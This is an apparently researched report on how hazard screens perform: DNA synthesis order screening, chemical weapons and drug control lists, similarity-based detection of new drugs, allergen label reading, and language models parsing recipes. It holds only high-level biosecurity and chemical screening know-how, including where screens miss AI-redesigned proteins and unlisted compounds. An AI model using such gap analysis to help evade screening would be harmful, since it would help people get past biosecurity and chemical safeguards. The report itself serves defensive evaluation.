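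Even 52.8% is generous, because the researchers counted a sequence as agreed if one tool flagged it and none of the others cleared it, so the other three could all be undecided. The figure measures agreement between tools, so it can't be compared directly with the recall in the NIST test. Alexanian and colleagues point out that tools can agree and still be wrong.

The difference between viruses and other microbes arises because viruses have few genes and use nearly all of them to exploit their hosts. Godbold and colleagues report that 24 of the 27 proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19 directly exploit the host. One thoroughly studied listed bacterium has about 5,700 protein-coding genes, and fewer than two dozen have a documented role in disease. An entry for a whole virus is therefore a good family definition, but an entry for a whole bacterium covers thousands of harmless genes.

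Godbold and colleagues argue that companies should not treat a bacterial or fungal gene as a sequence of concern if its function is unknown. Around 40–60% of predicted genes fall into this category, and a supplier has no grounds to refuse an order over a danger that no scientist has demonstrated. But their own evidence shows that this rule is risky. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease uses about 300 genes to manipulate its host, and researchers know the function of fewer than half. Databases also lag behind published research, so a tool may treat a gene as unknown after a laboratory has shown that it is harmful.

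A consortium of suppliers, tool developers and other specialists wrote a shared set of rules, which Alexanian and colleagues call a rubric, to settle the open conflicts. Members proposed changes, discussed them until no serious technical objection remained, and confirmed the result in a poll. The group made 23 proposals in 11 months and included 17 in the first version. One rule clears the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that every cell uses to build proteins.

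The rubric reduced conflicts by 44.3% for listed viruses, which the group had tackled first, but by only 10.7% overall. The number of "optional" sequences fell by just 0.3%. A committee can decide whether a virus belongs on the list, but its decision can't establish what an unstudied gene does. The developers have since updated their tools to follow the rubric, so the tools would now agree more often whether or not the rubric's decisions are right.

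### How the wording of guidance changes what gets flagged

*Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) compares several official definitions and finds vague wording that lets companies differ on whether a sequence contributes to disease. Gemler and colleagues measured how much these differences matter. After removing near-duplicates, they repeatedly screened 141,651 sequences that public records label as synthetic, using one tool, UltraSEQ, and changing one setting at a time. Most of the researchers work for Battelle, which makes UltraSEQ.

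| Type of sequence | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled toxin, listed virus, or harmful gene from another listed organism | 948 | 0.7% |
| Gene from a listed organism with no known harmful function | 1,478 | 1.0% |
| Harmful function, but not specific to a listed organism | 11,009 | 7.8% |
| None of these | 128,216 | 90.5% |

A company that flags everything specific to a listed organism or toxin would flag the first two groups, or 2,426 sequences, more than 60% of which have no known harmful function. US guidance from 2023 recommends that companies also start flagging harmful sequences from unlisted organisms, which would add the third group. Gemler and colleagues call this a 4.5-fold increase because the third group is 4.5 times as large as the first two together, but the new total would be about 5.5 times the old one. A company would flag 948 sequences under the narrowest reading,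 which covers only the first group, and 13,435, or 14 times as many, under the widest, which covers the first three.

Among the technical settings, how closely a sequence must resemble a known hazard mattered most, followed by the minimum length of a match. One stricter setting for resemblance cleared another 7,050 sequences. Whether a match had to be unique to a listed organism changed the number of cleared sequences by less than 0.2%, although NIST's disputes show that this condition can decide individual cases.

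These figures show how many sequences each reading flags, but not how many of the flags are right, because the study had no independent record of which sequences were dangerous. Gemler and colleagues also point out that, under the wider definition, a developer who adds more harmful sequences to a database creates more work for the companies that use it, so the most complete database could be the least attractive to buy.

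### Screening by function

Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond sequence similarity* that screening should move from comparing sequences toward predicting what they do, because similarity matching can flag harmless genes from listed organisms and miss harmful proteins that resemble no known hazard. Protein-design software makes the second problem more pressing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues stress-tested screening tools with AI-altered versions of hazardous proteins in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* and found that detection was uneven across tools. After updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to work.

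Abel and colleagues base their argument on how few possible proteins do anything useful. A protein has to fold into a workable shape and fit its target, and even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one random sequence in 100 billion may succeed. Their argument also depends on the working proteins sharing physical features that a trained model can learn, even when their sequences differ. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear how far such models can generalize to unfamiliar proteins.

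A screen also only has to establish whether a particular kind of harm can be ruled out, not what a protein does. Abel and colleagues suggest starting with small models that each look for one harmful function. A model could rule the function out, report it as likely, or return an uncertain result, and a human would review the order in the last two cases. The first models would cover toxins, because scientists best understand how their structure relates to their effects. Models for functions that depend on complicated interactions between a microbe and its host would come later.

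False alarms add up when there are many such models. If 100 models each wrongly flag 1% of harmless sequences, and their errors are independent, only about 37% of harmless sequences (0.99^100) would pass all of them, and the system would flag the other 63%. Abel and colleagues therefore also consider combining several predictions into one profile before deciding whether to flag an order.

Training data is another obstacle. Most experiments have measured natural proteins or close variants, often from a few well-studied organisms, so there is little evidence of how a model performs on proteins unlike these. Short sequences also contain less information for a prediction. Data on which changes leave a dangerous protein working could help somebody do harm, so Abel and colleagues want only secure institutions to hold it, with suppliers receiving the finished models. They propose a research programme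 and report no test of a complete system, so they have no recall figure to compare with NIST's.

Screening by function would still require a hand-built list, because somebody would have to write down which functions are harmful enough to flag. Abel and colleagues list the lack of agreed rules for this as their first open problem. *ADAPT* (2026) likewise argues that without a workable definition, governments can't write enforceable rules that go beyond lists of organisms. Godbold and colleagues want governments to draw up a standard list of harmful sequences with experts' help, but they leave open who would maintain it and who should have access. A public list would be easier to check for gaps, but it would give anyone planning harm a catalogue of dangerous genes.

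## Chemical control lists tested against new names and new compounds

Companies that screen DNA orders have the sequence itself, but customs officers and chemical suppliers usually have only a name on a document, perhaps with a registry number. The law they apply is about the molecule, so they have to work out which molecule the name refers to and whether a control list covers it. Checking the list can be trivial or very hard, depending on whether it names single chemicals or defines families.

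### Single chemicals and families

The Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. Its list of precursors, the ingredients for making chemical weapons, names each one separately and gives its registry number. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has three lists called schedules, which contain single chemicals and family definitions. A family definition describes a core structure and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it.

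Caffeine shows how such a definition works. Its core, called xanthine, has three nitrogen atoms that can each carry either a hydrogen atom or a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens). A family with those two choices at each position has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. Caffeine has three methyl groups, while theobromine, found in chocolate, and theophylline, an asthma medicine, have two each. If the definition also allows longer carbon chains, the family grows very quickly.

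| Allowed at each position | Choices per position | Members of the family |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or methyl | 2 | 8 |
| Hydrogen or a chain of up to 3 carbon atoms | 5 | 125 |
| Hydrogen or a chain of up to 10 carbon atoms | 880 | about 681 million |

These figures include branched chains and ignore mirror-image forms. Real entries can be similarly broad. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023), in *Expanding the Australia Group’s chemical weapons precursors control list*, report that the first entry in the treaty's Schedule 1 covers more than two million chemicals. It covers them whether or not anyone has made them, which a list of single chemicals can't do in practice.

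The Australia Group names chemicals one at a time because export control officers use its list, and most of them have little training in chemistry and little time for each shipment. They can look up a name or a number, but they can't tell from a name whether a molecule fits a structural definition. The treaty's schedules are mainly for its inspectors and officials, who know enough chemistry to interpret a family of compounds. The treaty is also harder to amend than the Australia Group's list, so it helps if each entry in the schedules covers future compounds.

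A list of single chemicals has to grow to cover another compound. In an earlier overview, Costanzi and Koblentz counted 65 chemicals on the Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List*. A later revision added 24 at once, and the current version has 91 entries. Costanzi Research, a website with annotated copies of the main control lists, dates that version to October 1, 2025.

Neither kind of list has to be complete for the ban on chemical weapons to work, because the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors may check, but a toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon is illegal even if no schedule lists it. A text filter has no such backup, because it usually can't detect what somebody intends to do with a chemical.

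### What names and registry numbers leave open

Control lists give one name for each chemical and no aliases. But under a note in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which updates the EU's export control list, an entry covers every chemical with the same structural formula, whatever its name or registry number. The note explicitly includes hydrates, which hold water in their crystals, and isotopically labelled forms, in which chemists have replaced some atoms with heavier or lighter versions of the same element. The Australia Group's own list has a nearly identical note.

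Registry numbers avoid the problem of aliases but have other problems. Ordinary caffeine has the number 58-08-2, while caffeine monohydrate has 5743-12-4. If caffeine were on a control list with only the first number, a program that compared numbers would miss the monohydrate, although the law would cover it. Mixtures can have their own numbers, so the number for a product that combines paracetamol and caffeine may not match the number of either ingredient. The European Commission therefore warns against treating registry numbers as unique identifiers.

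A compound that nobody has reported has no registry number, so a list of numbers can't include it until the registry does. A family definition can cover it from the day somebody makes it.

A listed number on an accurate shipping paper is therefore strong evidence that the chemical is controlled, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Number matching has high precision but uncertain recall, and its misses are hard to notice because the officer sees a valid number that isn't on the list.

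Listing the known members of a chemical family makes the family easier to use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, has a database that does this. Officers can search it without interpreting a structure, but it loses the family's coverage of compounds that chemists make later.

### Comparing structures instead of names

Software can instead apply the family definition. It converts the name or number into a molecular structure and redraws it in a standard form, so that caffeine and its hydrate come out the same. It then compares the result with every listed chemical and every family. To recognize the eight members of the caffeine family without a list of their names, the program would check whether the molecule has the xanthine core and whether each of the three nitrogen atoms carries hydrogen or methyl.

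Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool, in a project led by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (Stimson Center, 2023) describes tests in June, October and November 2022 with a database of eight control lists. Under the right circumstances, the tool quickly converted a name or number and found any matching entries. But it failed to convert some names, which testers then had to look up in outside databases such as PubChem. It also handled only one chemical at a time and could not pick out the chemical's name from a customs form. The Stimson Center concluded that frontline officers could not use the prototype directly.

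In 2026 American University released a successor, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW), as a free web application. Costanzi wrote new software to replace the commercial program the prototype ran on. CMF-CW checks a name or other identifier against several lists, including the treaty's schedules and the Australia Group list, and compares structures as well as text. The tool's recall depends largely on how often it converts names successfully, and the university's announcement doesn't give that rate.

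CMF-CW takes a chemical identifier as input, so a developer screening free text, such as a chatbot's reply, would first need a recognizer to find the chemical names. The sentence "Dissolve 5 g of caffeine monohydrate (99% pure) in warm water" also includes a quantity, a purity and an ordinary solvent. The recognizer has to pass on "caffeine monohydrate" without the figures, and the converter has to recognize that name.

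Each step loses some names. The literature-search system that Tirunagari and colleagues described found 92% of the chemical names in its test, but linked only 63% of the mentions it found to a database entry. If it linked true names at the same rate, it would have found and identified only about 58% of the names in the test (0.92 × 0.63). A structure converter might do better with systematic names, but not with brand names or descriptions.

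The developer also has to decide what to do with names that the software can't convert. Any of them could refer to a controlled chemical, but blocking them all would stop many harmless texts that contain an unfamiliar brand name or a typing error. A person can review them, but only if there aren't too many.

Structural codes such as InChI are easier to convert than names because they describe the molecule directly. Costanzi and colleagues propose adding these codes to the safety data sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals, so that officers can copy them into the software. That would help with shipments, but ordinary prose rarely contains such codes.

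Asking a general-purpose language model whether a chemical is controlled is simpler but less reliable. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about the precursor status of four listed chemicals, once by name and once by structural code. The models identified the chemical as a precursor in 44 of 64 answers (69%), but only seven answers cited a legal framework that fitted the chemical's actual status. When asked only for a general identification, the models mentioned that the chemical was a precursor in four of 64 answers. All four chemicals were on a list, so this small test doesn't show how often models wrongly call an uncontrolled chemical a precursor.

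### Three new drugs a week

Even perfect conversion can't match a compound to a list that doesn't cover it. New psychoactive substances, which are recreational drugs that were not covered by the UN drug conventions when the drugs appeared, show how often this happens. Many are slightly altered versions of controlled drugs.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects reports of new psychoactive substances from laboratories and governments. The number of different substances reported rose from 1,396 by October 10, 2025 (UNODC, 2025) to 1,525 by August 6, 2026 (UNODC, 2026), an increase of 129, or about three a week.

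| UNODC count | Substances reported in the period | Reported for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, as counted in October 2025 | 688 | 101 |
| 2024, as published in 2026 | 755 | 118 |
| 2025/6, preliminary | 698 | 110 |

The second row comes from UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026). About one in six of the 755 substances reported in 2024 was new, so a list of only the substances reported before that year would have included 637 of the 755, or 84%. This is a share of substances, not of sales or mentions in text, and a few common drugs may account for most of both.

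The number of substances first reported in 2024 also rose from 101 to 118 after October 2025, because reports were still arriving. A list updated from the UN's figures that October would have missed about 17 substances that had already reached the market in 2024. The preliminary figures for 2025/6 may rise in the same way.

Regional lists have further gaps. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Drugs Agency worried about spread of new synthetic molecules* (2026), and EUDA reports that its early warning system formally notified 50 new ones in 2025. If the UN and EUDA count in the same way, at least 475 of the substances on the UN's list are missing from the European one. Some of these may never have reached Europe, so the European list could be adequate for European police but not for a chatbot with users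 worldwide.

Old entries also accumulate. Of the 1,525 substances on the UN's list, 827 did not appear in reports for 2025/6. UNODC estimates that a new psychoactive substance stays on a national drug market for less than two years on average. A government that adds drugs by name may therefore list one only after sellers have moved on to another. The old entry still has some value, because the drug can return and people still write about it.

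A family definition could cover some of these drugs before they appear. UNODC's totals don't show how many, because they don't separate out the drugs that existing definitions already covered when they appeared. The totals also combine reports from 155 countries and territories with different laws, so they can't show whether family-wide bans reduce the number of new drugs or encourage manufacturers to find compounds outside the banned families.

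### Testing a screen in time order

Shao and colleagues tested how well software could recognize a new drug from its resemblance to drugs already controlled. They took 132 dated additions to US controls on drugs and other chemicals and, for each, rebuilt the set of controlled compounds as it stood before that date. A list of individual chemicals would by definition have missed each new compound at that point.

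The software compared the new compound with the earlier ones in two ways. It measured structural similarity from the small groups of atoms that each molecule contains:

Similarity = groups found in both molecules / groups found in either molecule

If one molecule has 30 such groups, another has 25, and they share 20, their similarity is 20 / (30 + 25 − 20), or 0.57. The software also compared nine physical and chemical properties. It combined the two results into one score and flagged any compound that scored above a fixed threshold. The researchers set that threshold to flag no more than 5% of a sample of 6,401 background compounds from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds.

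A more common test splits the compounds at random, using most as references and the rest as test cases. This makes the task too easy, because new drugs often come in series. Suppose chemists make five closely related compounds, one a year, and a researcher randomly sets aside 10% of all compounds for testing. The chance that all four relatives of a test compound are also set aside is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, so nearly every test compound from such a series has a close relative among the references. But the first of the five had no close relatives when it appeared. A time-ordered test includes these first members, which are the hardest to recognize, and doesn't let the software learn from later compounds.

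Shao and colleagues reported results separately for compounds with familiar and new core structures. They defined a molecule's core as its rings and the links between them, without the side groups. Caffeine and theobromine, for example, have the same core. A core counted as new if no earlier controlled compound in the reference set had exactly the same one.

| Additions to the US controls | Number | Flagged | Recall |
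|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar core structure | 58 | 57 | 98.3% |
| New core structure | 49 | 33 | 67.3% |
| All that the software could score | 107 | 90 | 84.1% |
| All, including 25 with too few earlier references | 132 | 90 | 68.2% |

The software missed 17 of the 107 compounds it could score, and 16 of these had a new core. It still caught two thirds of the 49 compounds with new cores, so it could detect resemblance without an exact match of the core. That share is uncertain because the sample is small, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 79%.

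The same numbers give a rough idea of how well family definitions cover new compounds. Definitions tied to the exact cores of already controlled drugs could have covered at most 58 of the 107 compounds (54%), the ones with familiar cores. They would have covered fewer if they also restricted the side groups. Lawmakers can write broader definitions that allow several cores, but they have to guess which changes to the core will leave a drug active.

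Shao and colleagues also tried adding predictions of whether a compound would act on any of 12 human proteins. The expanded screen caught 89 compounds instead of 90, gaining one and losing two, even though the predictions might be expected to help with new cores, since two quite different molecules can have the same effect. The predictions raised the scores of some background compounds too, so the researchers had to reset the threshold to keep false alarms at about 5%.

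Recall might be lower for drugs new to the market. The test dated each compound by when the US government controlled it. By then, the authorities already knew about the compound and may have controlled some of its relatives. The test also left out drugs the government never controlled, which may resemble the earlier ones less. The results apply mainly to drugs, since medicines and new psychoactive substances made up 88.5% of the compounds in the researchers' wider collection.

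### Harmless members of a family

A broader family definition covers more future hazards, but it can also cover harmless compounds. Costanzi and colleagues, who want the Australia Group to adopt some families, warn against including chemicals that pose little security risk. This matters especially for precursors, because many have legitimate industrial uses.

The number of false alarms a family of compounds causes depends more on how often its harmless members appear in shipments or texts than on how many members it has. Suppose regulators are worried about one rare member of the caffeine family. The eight-member definition would also flag texts about coffee, chocolate and asthma medicine. Extending it to 681 million members would add few false alarms by comparison, since chemists have never made most of those compounds and hardly anyone writes about them.

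Regulators can exempt caffeine, theobromine and theophylline by name, much as the milk list did for cocoa butter and cream of tartar. That would remove most false alarms, but only if the software recognizes each exempt compound under all its aliases. Otherwise it might allow "caffeine" and block a brand name for the same compound.

Similarity screens have the same difficulty, because two similar molecules can have very different effects. In the time-ordered test, the two-part screen flagged 4.39% to 5.35% of a separate set of background compounds, depending on the date. That rate may be tolerable for a laboratory that checks a few orders a day. However, if only one compound in 1,000 were hazardous and a screen had 84% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, less than 2% of the compounds it flagged would be hazardous.

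Shao and colleagues try to limit the harm from false alarms by considering both the compound and what the user wants to do. Their full system, ChemGuard-MS, uses a small language model to sort requests into four types: describing a compound, protecting people from it, making or altering it, and obtaining it. The system allows the first two types even if the software has flagged the compound. It blocks the other two if the compound is flagged, and holds them for review if it lacks the information to decide.

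The researchers tested this system on 82 compounds that the US government controlled after 2016 and 410 background compounds, using 64 standard requests for each. It blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain the controlled compounds and held the rest for review. The system could also consult a US government register, so it would not necessarily recognize 93.9% of new drugs. Matches in that register contributed to the flags for 59 of the 82 compounds. Of the other 23, the structure and activity scores flagged 18, or 78%.

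The system allowed 98.3% of requests for descriptions or safety advice, but it blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain the background compounds. Only 17 of these compounds caused a false alarm because of their scores. Another 86 were held for checks of their identity or source, so better records would prevent more delays than a better measure of similarity. The researchers had seen the wording of the test requests while developing the language model, so it would probably make more mistakes with requests from real users.

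## Studies of people reading allergen labels

Shoppers with food allergies screen label text by hand, and missing an allergen's name can cause a reaction. Until 2006, US manufacturers could list an ingredient such as casein without adding that it comes from milk, so readers had to know the names of ingredients derived from allergens. Researchers have measured how many parents knew these names.

### Ninety-one parents and 23 products

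In 2002 Preeti Joshi and colleagues at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine published a test of 91 parents of children with food allergies. The parents read the labels of 23 products sold in most US supermarkets and said whether each contained the food their child had to avoid. NutraIngredients-USA's *Labels confusing for food allergy sufferers* reports the results the team presented at a conference. Only four of the 60 parents avoiding milk recognized it on all 14 labels that indicated milk protein.

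| Food to avoid | Parents avoiding it | Parents who recognized it on every label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 60 | 4 | 7% |
| Soy | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| Peanut | 82 | 44 | 54% |
| Wheat | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Egg | 45 | 42 | 93% |

According to Progressive Grocer's *Study*, Joshi told reporters that the major problem with milk was symbols such as "D" for dairy. Words such as "casein" and "whey" also caused errors. Parents can learn those two words, and programmers can add them to a list. But "D" means dairy only because of its position on the package, so it is useless for searching text. Hettne and colleagues deleted single characters from their chemical dictionaries for this reason.

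The most common peanut error involved a chocolate product with "trace peanuts" on its label. The label used the plain word "peanuts", so a longer list of aliases would not have helped the parents who got this wrong. They may have thought a trace was too little to matter.

Just Food quotes Anne Munoz-Furlong, who led the patients' group Food Allergy & Anaphylaxis Network, complaining that the food industry used dozens of synonyms for allergens, such as "semolina" for wheat and "caseinate" for milk. Yet most of the parents avoiding wheat had perfect scores. The results for each food depend on which names were on the chosen packages, so they don't reliably show which allergen has the most confusing names overall.

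Of the families with perfect scores for milk or soy, 90% had seen the allergy clinic's dietitian, compared with 43% of those who made at least one mistake. This suggests teaching people the terms works, but the group with perfect scores had at most ten families. Parents who make an appointment with a dietitian may also be more careful readers to begin with.

### Why so few parents had perfect scores

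The 7% for milk doesn't mean that parents missed 93% of the milk labels, because one mistake in 14 was enough to spoil a perfect score. Suppose that a parent recognizes each label with the same probability, and that success on one label doesn't affect success on another. The chance of recognizing all of them is then that probability multiplied by itself once for each label:

Chance of a perfect score = (recall per label)^(number of labels)

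| Recall per label | Perfect on 5 labels | Perfect on 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 77% | 49% |
| 90% | 59% | 23% |
| 82% | 37% | 6% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.7% |

Recall of about 82% per label would explain the milk result. There were only five peanut labels, and recall of about 88% per label would explain why 54% of parents recognized all five. Most of the apparent gap between milk and peanut could therefore come from the difference in the number of labels.

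Real mistakes are not independent, since some labels are harder than others. If all 60 parents had recognized 13 of the milk labels and only four had understood the last one, 7% would still have had perfect scores, but average recall would have been 93%. That is the highest average possible, because 56 parents missed at least one label. If "D" caused as much trouble as Joshi suggested, the true average may lie between 82% and 93%, but it can't be calculated from the number of perfect scores alone.

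*Difficulties of caregivers of cow's milk allergy patients in understanding the labeling*, a later study, reports that 28 caregivers read 75.7% of labels correctly. The 7% in Joshi's test is the share of people who read all 14 labels correctly, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Someone with a 75.7% chance of reading each label correctly would have only a 2% chance of getting all 14 right.

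These caregivers most often recognized lactose, casein and whey protein. Their most common mistakes involved "lactil" and caramel color. They also struggled with small or unclear print, ingredients named in a foreign language, and ingredient lists that were hard to find on the package. Of these problems, a longer list of hazard terms could help only with the foreign words.

An average of 82% or even 93% would be good for one of the chemical dictionaries in the earlier tests, but it is worrying for a family that buys hundreds of packages a year, because each missed label may cause a reaction. Requiring a perfect score is harsh but closer to what the family needs.

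### Safe foods that parents avoid

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so an overcautious reader can score perfectly on it. Joshi's team also looked for unnecessary caution about soy. According to NutraIngredients-USA, 13 of the 27 parents avoiding soy wrongly considered foods with soybean oil or soy lecithin allergenic. This error is like a screen blocking safe text, and it leaves a child with fewer things to eat.

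The parents' caution about oil was unnecessary only if the oil was highly refined. Food allergies are reactions to protein, and refining removes nearly all the protein from oil. Kids With Food Allergies' *Living with Food Allergies* cites clinical studies showing that people with food allergies can safely eat highly refined oils. A less refined oil may still contain protein, and a shopper can't tell from the words "soybean oil" which kind is in the package.

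Avoiding lecithin, an additive that keeps oil and water mixed, is less clearly a mistake. European law exempts several soy ingredients from allergen labelling, including fully refined oil, but not lecithin. Parents who avoid it may be giving up food their child could tolerate, but they are treating it as a soy product, as the law does.

A list of milk terms that includes "lactose" suits people with lactose intolerance, who have trouble digesting the sugar itself and may need to limit even pure lactose. For people with a milk allergy, the list will sometimes over-block safe food, because they react only to the leftover protein that lactose may contain.

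Family definitions can be too broad for the reader as well. In the interviews for *I want to really crack this nut*, parents whose children were allergic to only some tree nuts objected to the phrase "contains tree nuts" because it kept them from buying products their children might have been able to eat. They wanted the label to name each nut.

### Putting the plain name on the label

Unfamiliar terms and vague terms on a label are different problems. A reader can learn that casein comes from milk, but can't find out what is in a "flavoring" by studying ingredient names, because the manufacturer has left that information out.

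Congress addressed both problems in the *Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004*, which applies to food labelled since January 1, 2006. As one reason for the law, Congress cited a recent study in which many parents could not identify ingredients derived from major allergens, a description that fits Joshi's test. The act also requires labels to give the plain name of any major allergen in flavorings, colorings and incidental additives, which manufacturers could previously declare in general terms or leave out.

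The manufacturer, who knows what went into the product, now has to translate technical ingredient names into plain ones, but the reader still has to check the whole ingredient list. The FDA warns that not every product with an allergen has a separate "Contains" statement. If a product contains both casein and whey, the word "milk" may appear only once, after either ingredient.

The law also covers a kind of false match. A manufacturer usually need not repeat an allergen's plain name if it already appears elsewhere in the ingredient list, unless it appears only in the name of an exempt ingredient. If a soup contains highly refined soybean oil, which is exempt, and a flavoring with soy protein, the "soybean" in "soybean oil" can't serve as the warning about the flavoring.

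Naming allergens plainly also counteracts misleading words on the front of the package. An older FDA article warned that manufacturers could legally call a product "nondairy" even if it contained casein, and that children had reactions every year because adults believed the word. A program that treats "nondairy" as proof that a product contains no milk would make the same mistake.

These duties cover only the major allergens. Someone allergic to mustard still has to know its other names and can't rely on an American label to list it when it's in a spice mix. The government can require disclosure of other allergens in spices and flavorings, but only after it issues a regulation.

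### American and European definitions of a derivative

American and European lawmakers both define allergens by family so that they don't have to list every derivative, but their definitions differ. US law covers an ingredient if it contains protein derived from a major allergen. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011) covers 14 groups. Most of its entries include the words "and products thereof", and some also list exceptions. The entry for milk explicitly includes lactose but exempts the sweetener lactitol and whey used to make distilled alcohol.

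| Ingredient | US allergen declaration | European allergen declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Casein | Yes | Yes |
| Lactose | Yes, unless free of milk protein | Yes |
| Highly refined soybean oil | No | No |
| Highly refined peanut oil | No | Yes |
| Wheat-based glucose syrup | Yes, if it contains wheat protein | No |
| Mustard | No | Yes |

The US test is closer to the medical cause of an allergy, but applying it to a borderline ingredient requires laboratory evidence. The European test depends on where the ingredient came from, which is easier to establish. It can also require warnings about ingredients with little or no protein, such as pure lactose. Those warnings may still be appropriate, since the European list covers intolerances as well as allergies.

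US manufacturers can seek an exemption for an ingredient in two ways. They can petition the government with scientific evidence that the ingredient causes no dangerous allergic response. The petition fails if the government doesn't decide within 180 days, unless it and the manufacturer agree on an extension. Alternatively, manufacturers can notify the government that the ingredient contains no allergenic protein, and may sell it as a non-allergen after 90 days unless the government objects. The government must publish petitions and notifications, so a developer can look up these exceptions before building a milk or soy filter.

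A developer who copied either law into a text screen would still need a table of milk products such as ghee and kefir, similar to the one families needed before 2006.

### Reactions since the laws took effect

Fleischer, Perry and colleagues (2012), in *Allergic reactions to foods in preschool-aged children*, followed 512 infants with a known or likely allergy to milk or egg. The median follow-up was three years, probably mostly after the US law took effect. The children had 1,171 reactions, including 834 to milk, egg or peanut. Of those 834, 741 were accidental and 93 happened after someone gave the child the food on purpose.

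Contemporary Pediatrics' *Food allergy* (2012) breaks down the causes:

| Cause of accidental reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Forgetting, reduced supervision or not checking ingredients thoroughly | 64.9% |
| Misreading the label | 15.8% |
| Contact with another food | 15.1% |
| Mistakes in preparing food | 4.1% |
| Manufacturer's labelling error | 0.1% |

About 117 accidents therefore involved a misread label, and only about one involved a manufacturer's labelling error. The breakdown doesn't separate people who failed to understand a word from people who overlooked it, so we can't tell from it how many reactions still came from unfamiliar names. The largest group also includes people who didn't check the ingredients properly, and a more complete list of terms would not help them.

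Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Causes for High Rates of Allergic Reactions in Children* reports that the families had received written and spoken instructions on avoiding the foods. But someone other than a parent had provided the food in half of all reactions. Every grandparent, teacher and babysitter who feeds a child has to know what to look for, and plain names make that much easier to explain than a page of milk derivatives.

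Labels were more to blame in the early results of another study, *Unexpected allergic reactions to food, a prospective study*. Of 15 reactions to packaged food, only seven happened to patients who had read the label well, and four of those seven labels mentioned neither the allergen nor possible contamination. At most three of the 15 reactions, then, could have come from a careful reader failing to understand a warning.

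These numbers are tiny, and they differ from the infant study's partly because this study counts missing contamination warnings. In later results from *Unexpected allergic reactions to food*, packaged products caused 52 of 118 reactions among 152 adults. The researchers had 47 suspect products analysed, and a third contained the suspected allergen. They mention labelling problems and patients' risk-taking as the main causes, but these results don't show how many patients misunderstood a term.

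Neither study repeated Joshi's test with the new labels, so how much plain naming helps remains uncertain. It should help most with words such as "casein". It doesn't solve the problem of "trace peanuts", because warnings about accidental traces follow different rules. Kalb, Trendelenburg and colleagues (2013) explain in *Insufficient labelling of allergen traces in foodstuffs* that European law let producers decide whether and how to warn about traces. In a survey that FARE describes, consumers most often preferred the wording "not suitable for people with ___ allergy" (29.3%). People with the allergy know from that wording to avoid the food, without having to judge the risk themselves as they do when they read "trace".

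### Language models reading recipes

A language model could in principle convert ingredient names in place of the manufacturer, including in recipes that no labelling law covers. *Improving Personalized Meal Planning with Large Language Models* comes fairly close to testing this. The researchers had GPT-4o write 15 meal plans with compound ingredients, which are made from several others, as pesto is made from basil, oil, nuts and cheese. They then asked three models to break these compound ingredients down into basic ones, and nutritionists reviewed the answers.

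Llama-3 70B had an F measure of 0.894, GPT-4o 0.842, and Mixtral 8x7B 0.690. Even the best of these 2024 models made a fair number of errors, although omitting an herb counts the same as omitting milk in this score. Newer models may do better. Breaking pesto into its ingredients, as in this test, is also a different task from recognizing derivatives, such as knowing that casein comes from milk.

*FAM-Bench* (Mao, Medisetti and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on diets for 13 health conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease, but not on allergies. The models had to judge whether a recipe suited a person with a given condition and name the ingredients that made it suitable or unsuitable. Eight models averaged an F measure of only 0.303 for naming the ingredients. Asking them to reason step by step barely changed this (0.300), but giving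 them lists of helpful and harmful foods for each condition raised it to 0.523.

This is some evidence that a hand-built list can help a language model, even though the model's vocabulary is far larger than the list. But the researchers had used the same food lists to produce the correct answers, so the lists also showed the models what the test would count as correct. A model that named a harmful ingredient missing from the list would have lost marks. Nutrition professionals who reviewed the rules noticed that the lists lacked some varieties of white rice, and onions for people with acid reflux, which Mao and colleagues then added.

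Other tests use matching rules that hide the errors that matter for a milk screen. *The Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Transforming Unstructured Text* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 for identifying recipe ingredients. The software accepted only exact matches, so it marked correct answers wrong if they were spelled differently. According to the paper, the score is probably too low.

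Loose or incomplete rules can also make a model look better than it is. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) is mainly about medical images but includes a test with recipes and six allergens. The researchers counted an allergen as present if the ingredient list named it and no negating word appeared within 80 characters of its first mention. If their rule for dairy didn't recognize "ghee", a model that called a ghee recipe dairy-free would be marked correct.

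Food recommendations are harder to check than ingredient names, because one unsuitable item can spoil an otherwise good answer. *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (2023) examined 56 diets that the chatbot wrote for imaginary people with food allergies. In a nut-free diet, almond milk would be an unsuitable item. A list containing "almond" would catch it, while a list of milk terms would wrongly flag it as dairy.

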